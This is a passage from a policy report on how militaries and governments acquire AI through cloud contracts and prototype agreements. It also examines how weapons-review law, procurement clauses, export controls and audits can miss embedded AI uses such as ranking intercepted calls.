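The Pentagon has also signed agreements specifically for AI. In July 2025 it gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI agreements worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Pentagon did not specify the missions, though it had previously said it wanted AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection.

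These agreements differ from a cloud contract in nearly every way that matters to a reviewer. They were entirely about AI, so the Pentagon could not have acquired it by accident. It dealt with the developers directly rather than through a host or integrator. It used "other transactions", a type of agreement for research, prototypes and some production that is exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation. As Tillipman explains, the terms of such an agreement are whatever the two sides negotiate, so an agency can secure broad rights of use and a company can insist on restrictions.

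The public learned the companies' names and the contract sums, but not the terms. Some of the terms emerged in September 2026, after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the four original agreements and later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from warfighting and intelligence to logistics.

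The agreements covered much more than software. The companies would advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on their models and join its officials in simulated scenarios. The Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on military missions to help them develop their technology. The companies were also to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest and argued for independent assessment. Her objection has some force, because a prototype agreement is one of the few arrangements that pays anyone to consider a model's risks before the model is widely used, and the Pentagon assigned part of that work to the sellers.

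The records show the prototypes becoming everyday tools through contract amendments. Later versions of the agreements list additional deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions. An amendment with OpenAI dated 27 February 2026 reflects the company's move onto classified networks. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside government staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world. The government completely redacted a section of the amendment headed "System Oversight". The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but that proves little so far because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

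eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* describes a similar origin for the unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, calling it "the fruition" of Google's July agreement. If eWeek is right, an agreement to develop prototypes led within five months to a product on 3 million desktops. The redactions make it difficult to check how one led to the other.

Even AI that a government buys openly can end up in places not named in the original contract. The prototype agreements grew after they were signed, much as the JWCC catalogue does. But an amendment needs the developer's signature, so Anthropic could and did refuse a follow-up deal for classified networks that lacked the prohibitions it wanted. A cloud supplier that adds a service to JWCC under pre-approved wording has no comparable chance to bargain, and a developer whose model sits inside an integrator's product may not even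 be asked.

### Why governments buy this way

Officials have good reasons to buy AI through existing contracts, and some of the alternatives are worse, so it would be wrong to treat the practice as carelessness.

Low prices are the most obvious way AI enters through these contracts. Under JWCC the military pays no more than a commercial customer, and a large buyer can get further discounts. In June 2026 Amazon offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits (Konkel 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). An agency may build its work around a cheap service and have to pay much more later. JWCC's negotiators addressed one simple form of this risk by refusing free trials that automatically turn into paid orders, but no clause can stop staff from coming to depend on a service.

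Buying from an existing contract is also fast. A logistics office that waits two years for a custom translation tool spends those two years translating repair manuals by hand. If the tool is for office work, a long negotiation over its military uses would achieve very little. But the logistics office and the intelligence directorate may both get the tool through the same quick route.

The Pentagon also wants a choice of suppliers. An official told Vincent that it would keep building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one company. JWCC supports that aim by requiring each supplier to explain how the military could move its data elsewhere. Still, of the roughly $1 billion the Pentagon had committed under JWCC by September 2026, 55% went to Amazon and 28% to Microsoft, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its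 next big cloud contract* (2026). The $1 billion total is about a ninth of the $9 billion ceiling, so ceilings are a poor guide to what a military has bought.

JWCC's planned successor, the Unified Cloud Marketplace, is meant to widen the choice. A draft plan from May 2026 divides it into three tiers: one for the largest cloud companies, one for a broad range of software and other cloud services, and one for small or innovative firms (DefenseScoop, 2026). The first contract, for the largest companies, has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years. Bids were due on 6 October 2026, and officials projected an award between July and September 2027, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon expects to invite bids for the other two tiers in early 2027. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) lists AI and advanced data analytics among the first contract's objectives,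 and another third-party marketplace among its desired features. AI is therefore a stated purpose of the new contract, but bidders still do not have to say which AI services they will sell in its later years.

More suppliers do not necessarily mean better terms. Tillipman argues that the same commercial methods that make it hard for companies to enforce limits on use also make it hard for the government to obtain transparency, audit rights, data protection and safeguards against lock-in. She considers the government's failure to protect itself the more serious problem. JWCC is a partial exception, since its negotiators had the money and staff to write their own addendum and secured activity logs, portability and control over individual services. An agency that accepts a free upgrade to its office licence has no money or staff for negotiating the terms of that upgrade.

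Security also favours large existing contracts, because officials can accredit a platform once and let many units use it. Security was important in Britain's and NATO's purchases of Google Distributed Cloud, which already offered Gemini models when Google announced each deal. A connected cloud can receive a new model overnight. On an air-gapped installation such as NATO's, somebody has to carry the new software in and check the files. That person could also ask what the software can do and who intends to use it.

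## Why weapons law and procurement rules can miss embedded AI

Officials don't have to ask what a piece of software can do unless a rule applies to it. Weapons rules cover only weapons, and AI procurement rules cover only purchases that count as AI. A ministry might, for example, get a language model as part of an office software agreement and later use it to rank intercepted calls. The model could then fall outside both sets of rules without anyone breaking the law.

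### Weapons, means and methods of warfare

Article 36 reviews cover new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but Additional Protocol I does not define these terms. On a common reading, a weapon is the thing that directly causes harm, means of warfare also include other equipment used in an attack, and a method is a way of fighting. The ministry's model does not directly harm anyone, so a lawyer who wanted a review would have to classify it as a means or method of warfare.

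There is a reasonable argument for reviewing existing software when a military starts using it for targeting. If a military directorate begins choosing targets from a machine-ranked list, it has changed how its side decides whom to attack, even though its missiles are the same. States must review a new weapon, means or method at its "study, development, acquisition or adoption", as Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). The word "adoption" supports the argument because a ministry can acquire software for logistics and adopt it for targeting years later.

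The case for legal review becomes stronger as software gets closer to the attack. Armies have long used maps and telephones to choose targets, and nobody expects these to undergo legal review. But if the ministry configures a tool to nominate targets, its lawyers can examine whether the tool distinguishes soldiers from civilians. They would struggle to examine a general summariser in the same way because it has no particular task. Its summary of an intercepted call may lead to an air strike, an arrest or nothing at all. Each government decides for itself whether advisory software needs review. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the Protocol, though the US reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policies.

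Allenhöfer argues that AI needs more than one review because updates and retraining change what a system does. Once the changes pass a certain threshold, the state has to review the system again. She wants supply contracts to oblige manufacturers to accept repeat reviews and make any changes those reviews require. A company that builds targeting software for armies could agree to that, but a cloud company that updates one translation model for all its customers has little reason to delay the update while one ministry's lawyers review it. On an air-gapped network, however, the ministry could keep the old version until the review was finished.

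### Directive 3000.09 and the officer who picks the target

The Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons are more precise. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has selected, but it can still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and prioritize the selected ones.

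Both definitions start from a weapon system, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, along with cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. Suppose a language model produces a list of ten locations where enemy vehicles may be hiding. How the directive treats it depends on what happens to the list:

- An analyst reads the list and puts it in a report. No weapon system is involved, so the directive does not apply.
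- The software sends the list to a control station for armed drones, and an officer chooses which location to strike. The whole arrangement is probably a semi-autonomous weapon system. It needs rigorous testing, but not the directive's special approval by senior officials.
- The software sends drones to attack all ten locations without asking anyone. This is an autonomous weapon system, and three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before it enters service.

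Even when an autonomous weapon requires senior review at the Pentagon, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt from it. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet required the review, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023).

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and they may exercise that judgment well before the weapon fires. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which the text does not require. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*,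 from the Washington think tank CSIS, made the same correction about the 2012 version.

Advisory software avoids the strictest review because a human is involved, but the directive sets no minimum time for an officer's decision. A system can therefore count as semi-autonomous even if the officer studies each target for only ten seconds. NOTUS wrote that Claude had reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, since many officers can work at once.

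It is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders falls under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or munition, although the decision to strike may come from the software that commands it. They would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon system to any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

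That definition would still leave out a program that recommends targets to an officer. Bondar and Mande also write, more broadly, that the directive would then cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, this could include the ministry's translation service and require a weapons review for much of the office's software. The Pentagon would have to decide whether it meant the narrower or the broader wording.

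A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the latest one available. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding or shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he worried less about the revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he thought Congress could usefully require human judgment by law.

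A Senate committee has drafted such a law. Its defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reported. Much of what advisory software does counts as planning an attack, so the bill would reach systems that the directive misses, but it does not define what human judgment is required. As of June, the bill had not reached the Senate floor. The previous year's defence act includes a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, and the framework can cover models that are not part of a weapon.

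### The European Union's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that a company sells, or an organisation uses, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. General services rarely have an exclusively military purpose, and Recital 24 of the Act covers cases where purposes change or overlap.

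| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a system only for military use | No |
| A company sells a system for civilian use, and an army later uses it | Not to the army's use, even if the army modifies the system |
| A company sells a system for both civilian and military use | Yes, and the seller must comply, but the army's use stays outside |
| Police or an aid agency use a military system for their own work | Yes, and the new user must make sure that the system complies |

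A supplier that also sells the ministry's office assistant to businesses therefore has the same duties under the Act as it would without the ministry as a customer. The exclusion applies to AI systems, so the developer of a general-purpose model on the European market keeps its separate duties for the model. The ministry may benefit from the resulting testing and documentation, but these will mostly concern civilian uses. The Act places no duty on the intelligence directorate when it starts ranking callers for national security purposes.

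Suppose the police then start using the directorate's tool to find car thieves. The Act applies again because this is law enforcement. Whether the Act covers the same software therefore depends on how it is used, which an outsider may not be able to tell.

The recital justifies the military exclusion partly on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. For the ministry's ranking tool, that framework includes Article 36, under which a government may decide that the tool needs no review.

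### Civilian buying rules and the word processor

Whether American rules on buying AI apply depends partly on the type of product. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22 on AI purchases. The memorandum uses a definition from the Advancing American AI Act, which covers software that uses AI, including AI built into another system, but excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation. M-25-22 also does not apply to AI in national security systems.

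The memorandum's exclusion depends on how ordinary a product is, not on how it is used. An agency that buys a model to detect fraud has to follow the memorandum, but an agency whose word processor gains an assistant probably does not, even if its staff use the assistant to look for fraud.

GSA then proposed a much broader rule. On 6 March 2026 it released a draft contract clause that it planned to add to all existing and new schedule contracts, and it gave industry two weeks to comment, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the government had recently ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The draft would have settled much of the dispute with Anthropic in the government's favour.

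GSA's draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system "must not refuse" to produce an answer or analysis because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would override any conflicting commercial terms, including an acceptable use policy. The contractor would also be responsible for the developer's compliance, even if the developer had signed no agreement with the government.

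The draft would not have required suppliers to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers set during training, so a refusal learned in training could have survived. The bar would have applied mainly to controls around the model, such as filters and standing instructions. The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* that every modern foundation model has safeguards against requests such as instructions for building weapons. It asked GSA to state that legal, security and essential safety refusals could stay. The parties to an individual order could also have agreed to revise the licence and the bar, so a supplier with enough bargaining power might have kept some limits.

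Other parts of the draft would have given agencies more information than they usually get, making them much less likely to discover a new AI service by accident. Contractors would have had to disclose every AI system they used in performing the contract within 30 days of its award, and report within seven days any change that materially weakened a model's safety guardrails in ways that affected lawful use. They would also have had to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days' access to a major new model before the old one was removed. Agencies could have run their own tests at any time.

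### The June draft

GSA published a revised AI contract clause on 17 June after heavy criticism from industry (*GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the revision with the first version.

| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", with no definition | Large language models that process government data |
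| Embedded AI | No express exemption | Exempt in common commercial products |
| "Incidental" AI | No express exemption | Exempt, with no definition of "incidental" |
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must maximise use of US-controlled models |
| Other suppliers | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers |

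The March draft may have exempted word processors without saying so, because it took its definition of an AI system from the same statute as M-25-22. The June draft exempts them explicitly. Its narrower licence also covers only a model's commercially available features. This suggests that the government would get the model with its ordinary refusals, though Crowell & Moring do not discuss what happened to the bar on refusing.

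The revised clause covers fewer products but could appear in more contracts. The March version was for GSA's schedule contracts, while the June version amends GSA's acquisition regulation generally, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026) adds that GSA may use it in other government-wide contracts. Neither version would apply to the Pentagon's JWCC cloud contract, which GSA did not award.

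GSA held a public listening session on 14 July. Alston & Bird reported that suppliers still wanted changes afterwards. Comments closed on 3 August. GSA does not appear to have published a final clause by early December 2026, so agencies still depend on the terms of each contract.

### A word processor, a map and a ranked caseload

The June exemption is easiest to apply to a word processor with an assistant. An officer could paste in forty translated calls and ask which speakers sound hostile, and the assistant would remain exempt, however sensitive the calls, because it is embedded in a common commercial product. But if an agency buys the assistant under its own name and at its own price, as it can with Microsoft's Copilot, a contracting officer could reasonably treat it as a separate language model, so the same assistant in the same program might be exempt in one agency and covered in another.

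The other example in the text is map navigation. A driver who asks a map for the quickest route to a depot is clearly using an exempt product. A military headquarters might use a commercial mapping platform with a language model that answers questions about satellite pictures, such as which farms along a road have new vehicles outside. This platform is a map, and many businesses may use it, but it does much more than navigate. If the picture analysis involves no language model, the clause does not apply. It also does not apply to the ministry's transcription service or to most face recognition.

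A case-management system shows the weakness of the "incidental" exemption. Suppose an immigration agency buys software to store 10,000 files and pass them between offices. A language model reads each file and scores how suspicious it looks. Staff can investigate 500 cases a month and start with the highest scores, so the scores determine which 5% of people they investigate first. The vendor can still say that the scores are incidental, because the agency's core requirement was file storage and storage makes up nearly all of the price.

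The software is probably too specialised to count as a common commercial product, so its exemption would depend on the word "incidental", which is undefined. Holland & Knight (2026) warn contractors that the boundaries of the exemptions are "not self-defining" and that they should expect someone to test what counts as "incidental". The better reading is that a score which decides whom officials investigate is not incidental, however little it costs. But the vendor could take the software outside the clause by replacing the language model with an older statistical method, and the agency could go on investigating the same people.

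### Incidental, supporting and core use

Some exemption is necessary because a company that delivers furniture to an army base might otherwise have to report the AI in its email program, route planner and accounting software. Officials would receive thousands of such reports and could easily overlook one about a system that ranks people. The Coalition argued that heavy requirements would also drive suppliers away and raise prices. It pointed to California, where a broad definition in draft privacy rules could have covered spreadsheets and calculators. The state later limited the definition to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions.

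The Coalition suggested dividing AI by its role in the contractor's work and applying the clause only to core use, where AI directly produces the contract's outputs or makes decisions. The clause would not cover incidental use (embedded commercial tools) or supporting use (custom workflows that help with the work but do not drive what the contractor delivers).

This works well for the furniture company, whose email program will stay incidental for as long as the company delivers furniture. It works less well for general infrastructure contracts, where the supplier delivers a tool and the government decides how to use it. The ministry's language model arrived as an office aid and later became central to intelligence work, and no contract officer had any reason to reclassify it in between.

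Ranking also makes it hard to distinguish supporting use from core use. In the earlier example, the directorate's search found 400 calls, the model scored them, and an officer read the top twenty. The officer makes every decision to monitor or arrest somebody, so the vendor can call the model a supporting tool. But the model alone determined which 380 calls nobody would read. California's test is also hard to apply here, because the software does not obviously replace the officer.

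A more durable line would depend on how the output affects people, and officials would have to redraw it whenever the use changed. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 already takes this approach, treating AI as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must then assess that impact. The immigration agency's scores might well qualify, regardless of how they are classified under GSA's clause. M-25-21 puts the duty on the agency, which knows how it uses the software, rather than on the supplier, which may not. Like M-25-22, however, it does not apply to national security systems, which an American intelligence unit would normally use for its ranking.

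## Export controls when AI is sold as a service

Suppose the ministry that ranks intercepted calls is foreign and its suppliers are American. The ministry's own government decides whether to review the software, and the US government's main power is to stop a product from leaving the country.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technical knowledge. An exporter finds its product's code on the list and checks whether exporting it to the buyer's country requires a licence. It must then consider who the buyer is, because a product that could go to a Chinese hospital without a licence may need one if the exporter knows that it is going to the Chinese armed forces.

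The rules are strictest for military intelligence agencies in a few countries, including China and Russia. They cover every product under US jurisdiction, and Americans also need a licence to provide services that support these agencies. Such services could include a cloud account. Israel is not one of these countries, so the rule would not have applied to Microsoft's work for Unit 8200.

### A server, a file and an account

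A ministry could get a language model by buying a server with advanced chips, taking a copy of the model's weights to run on its own machines, or opening an account with an American cloud company and sending its questions there.

The server is the easiest to control because customs officers can inspect it and advanced AI chips are on the US export control list. The weights are a file, and sending software or technology abroad electronically is also an export. With the account, the ministry receives only the model's answers.

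BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also advised that letting foreigners remotely use software hosted on a US server is not an export, as long as they cannot download the program and do not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. The ministry might therefore need a licence to obtain its own copy of a model, but not to use the same model remotely, even at 20,000 calls a day.

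Export controls are weakest when AI is sold as a hosted service, although this is where the supplier has the most practical control. The supplier can close an account in an afternoon, but it cannot easily recover a server or a copied file. A product with "cloud" in its name is not necessarily a hosted service. Selling Google's air-gapped cloud abroad, for example, means sending hardware and software across a border.

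### Attempts to control remote access

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and reported foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal concerned infrastructure on which customers can run software they choose, so it might not have covered an account for a ready-made translation service. The comment period closed that April, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule.

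The Cloud Security Act, a later and weaker proposal that Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in Congress in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Some chip licences now also require customer checks. Under terms printed in the Federal Register, buyers of certain advanced chips in China must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

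In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Closed-weight models are those whose developers do not publish the weights. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. The rule would also have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

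The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally withdrew the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 and issued a narrower one the same day. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An operator that starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company must also apply for a licence, even if its chips are already in place. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

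The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,832 (1,979 × 8), and the limit is equal to about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). An operator in Spain could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without this licence. It would need the licence to rent out 400 in each of two data centres that it ran as a linked whole, because the rule would count all 800 together.

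The ministry would need far fewer chips. If one H100 transcribes speech 50 times faster than people talk, it can process the directorate's 1,000 hours of daily calls in 20 hours. Translation and summaries would take more chips, but probably not hundreds. The limit suits a rule aimed at companies that train or run advanced models at large scale, but it would not cover most intelligence offices, even in the embargoed countries.

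The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, so it may still change. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

Under the November rule, BIS still regulates access through the chips, but a bill in Congress would let it regulate access directly. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, covers a foreign person's use of a US-controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. In export law, an item can be software as well as a chip, so officials could use this power to control the ministry's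 account. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, gave surveillance through location tracking or biometric identification as an example of what the bill should stop. He told the House that the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the printed text lists no countries.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it there in August. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

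The European Union's catch-all control on cyber-surveillance items has been in force since September 2021. Under the regulation, exporting includes making software available electronically to someone outside the EU. This might cover hosted software, though national authorities have to decide whether using a program without downloading it counts. Either way, the control would not cover a general translation service.

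### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls that are almost the reverse of the US November rule. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but excludes access through websites, apps, software-as-a-service and programming interfaces (which let one program use another), according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

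The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and restrict 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, describes the thresholds for models. The core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

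- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten.

Suppose the ministry wants to use ERNIE 5.0, a closed Chinese model with more than two trillion parameters. Under the draft, the developer needs a licence to supply a copy for the ministry's own air-gapped network. The draft does not apply if the ministry opens an account and sends its translated calls to the developer's servers, even though the analyst could ask the same questions and get the same answers.

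| What the ministry gets | US rules, December 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A server with advanced chips | Licence for many destinations | Not covered, since the catalogue lists technology rather than equipment |
| A copy of unpublished weights | No list entry for weights, but limits on embargoed countries and restricted users | Licence if the model meets a threshold |
| An account on a cloud | Usually no licence, except for certain users and for large amounts of computing power | Not covered |

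The draft's distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep technology in Chinese hands, because a foreign customer with an account cannot copy the model or resell it. It makes much less sense as a way to prevent misuse. China's commerce ministry also gave that as a purpose, and mentioned systems that write and alter malicious software on their own. Someone who wants malicious software can obtain it through a programming interface, unless the developer notices or the model refuses.

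The draft would also ban exports of high-performing AI agents built specially or mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. A general-purpose agent that a foreign army adapts for its own use would not meet that description.

Technology that developers have already released openly is also exempt. Rong notes that the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would not be restricted, even though both models exceed two trillion parameters. The ministry could therefore download one of them and run it on its closed network without permission from anyone in China.

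Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. The final catalogue appears not to have been published by early December, but exporters have had to register certain transfers in advance since 16 October. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use abroad, according to a state-affiliated account cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners were using DeepSeek's models before it registered.

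### Complete packages as a policy aim

The US government wants to sell more American AI abroad while keeping some customers from getting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security combined new restrictions with a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's official term for AI.

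On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which told the Commerce Department to set up a programme inviting groups of companies to propose "full-stack" AI export packages. Each package must include chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking, data preparation systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for particular uses. The order's examples of uses are civilian, such as education, health care and farming. Chosen packages can receive federal support, including loans and loan guarantees. Commerce sought public comment on the programme that October.

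The order makes bundling a condition of taking part, so a foreign government that wants help for its hospitals may get storage, translation and a language model in the same deal. The package resembles the ministry's original agreement, except that the supplier's government has encouraged the sale.

The order requires each package to include measures to secure its models and systems, and requires suppliers to comply with US export controls, rules on investment abroad and policies on end users. The security measures mainly protect the technology from theft and attack. The compliance requirement adds no new limit on what a lawful customer may do, so it has the same gaps as those rules. The order does not require suppliers to ask whether a translation service sold to a health ministry will later serve an intelligence directorate. Commerce could add that requirement when it selects packages, which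 would be a good time because companies asking for a government loan have a reason to accept terms.

### The assurances from G42

Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already tried attaching conditions to a sale. In April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, which would run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. US officials worried about G42's ties to China.

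The two companies signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they had developed with both governments. G42 agreed to follow US trade and security rules, remove Chinese equipment from its operations, and check its customers' identities. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board. He told Reuters in May 2024 that if G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

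Unlike an export licence, this agreement can cover services, because the parties set its terms, and it continues after delivery. But Microsoft has to enforce it against a company in which it owns a stake, and a supplier may hesitate to take a large customer to arbitration. The US government's power comes from its control over chip exports. Advanced chips need a licence for export to the Emirates, so officials can delay the next shipment if they object to how the last one was handled.

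Little is publicly known about compliance. Neither the full agreement nor any independent audit of it appears to be public. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the Emirates under earlier licences, and that in September the Commerce Department had approved shipments equivalent to 60,400 more, with stricter safeguards. The approvals suggest that officials were satisfied, or at least wanted the sales to continue. In the January debate on remote access, Representative Gabe Amo accused Trump of loosening controls on chips for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates without strong guardrails.

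### The cost to ordinary customers

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act argue that a foreign adversary should not be able to rent technology it cannot buy. This argument is strong for training, because a company that rents thousands of chips to train a model can keep the model after the rental ends, which gives it much of the benefit of owning the chips. The argument is weaker for a translation service. The customer keeps the translated calls, which may be all an intelligence agency wants, but the supplier can stop the service and may have records of its use.

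Checking customers also costs money. A cloud company that spent $50 checking each of 100,000 foreign business customers would pay $5 million, mostly to confirm that shops and engineering firms were what they said they were. The November rule requires data centres to investigate even the indirect owners of their customers, which can take much longer. BIS limited the burden by setting a high threshold and exempting the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. To cover speech transcription, it would have to lower the threshold to a level that thousands of ordinary businesses would exceed.

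Some customers who lost access to an American AI service would switch to other tools. OpenAI's Whisper and several strong Chinese language models are free to download, so an army that lost its American account could run similar tools itself. Its translations might be worse for a while, and the American supplier could no longer cut the service off. Large clusters of advanced chips are much harder to replace, so controls on them are more likely to work.

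Identity checks would help most against a customer that hides behind a shell company. They would do little about a ministry that openly signs up for office software and later finds another use for it, because its name, address and payment details would be genuine.

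## What a cloud provider can know about its customer's use

Somebody would have had to audit the invented ministry's use of the cloud to notice that it had started ranking intercepted calls. Most of what companies and governments call AI auditing does not examine how a customer uses the cloud.

A model audit covers a developer and what it has built. The auditor might test whether the model helps with nerve agents, or check whether the company follows its own safety rules. A deployment audit covers one installation, including who can log in, where the data are stored, and whether the filters work. Security accreditation is mostly deployment auditing. A use audit covers what the customer does with the system, and to whom.

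| Audit | Typical question | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Can the model help someone build a weapon, and do the safeguards work? | Test results, training records, incident reports, the model itself | The developer |
| Deployment | Who has access, and which services and filters are on? | Settings, access lists, security tests, activity logs | The cloud host and the customer, each for its own part |
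| Use | Whose calls is the customer transcribing, and what happens to those people? | Recordings, requests and answers, warrants, the decisions that followed | The customer |

The ministry could do very well in both a model audit and a deployment audit without either auditor learning that its twelve analysts are ranking 20,000 telephone calls a day. The model auditor might confirm that the language model refuses to discuss nerve agents, and the deployment auditor might find that only those twelve analysts have access and that the data never leave the country.

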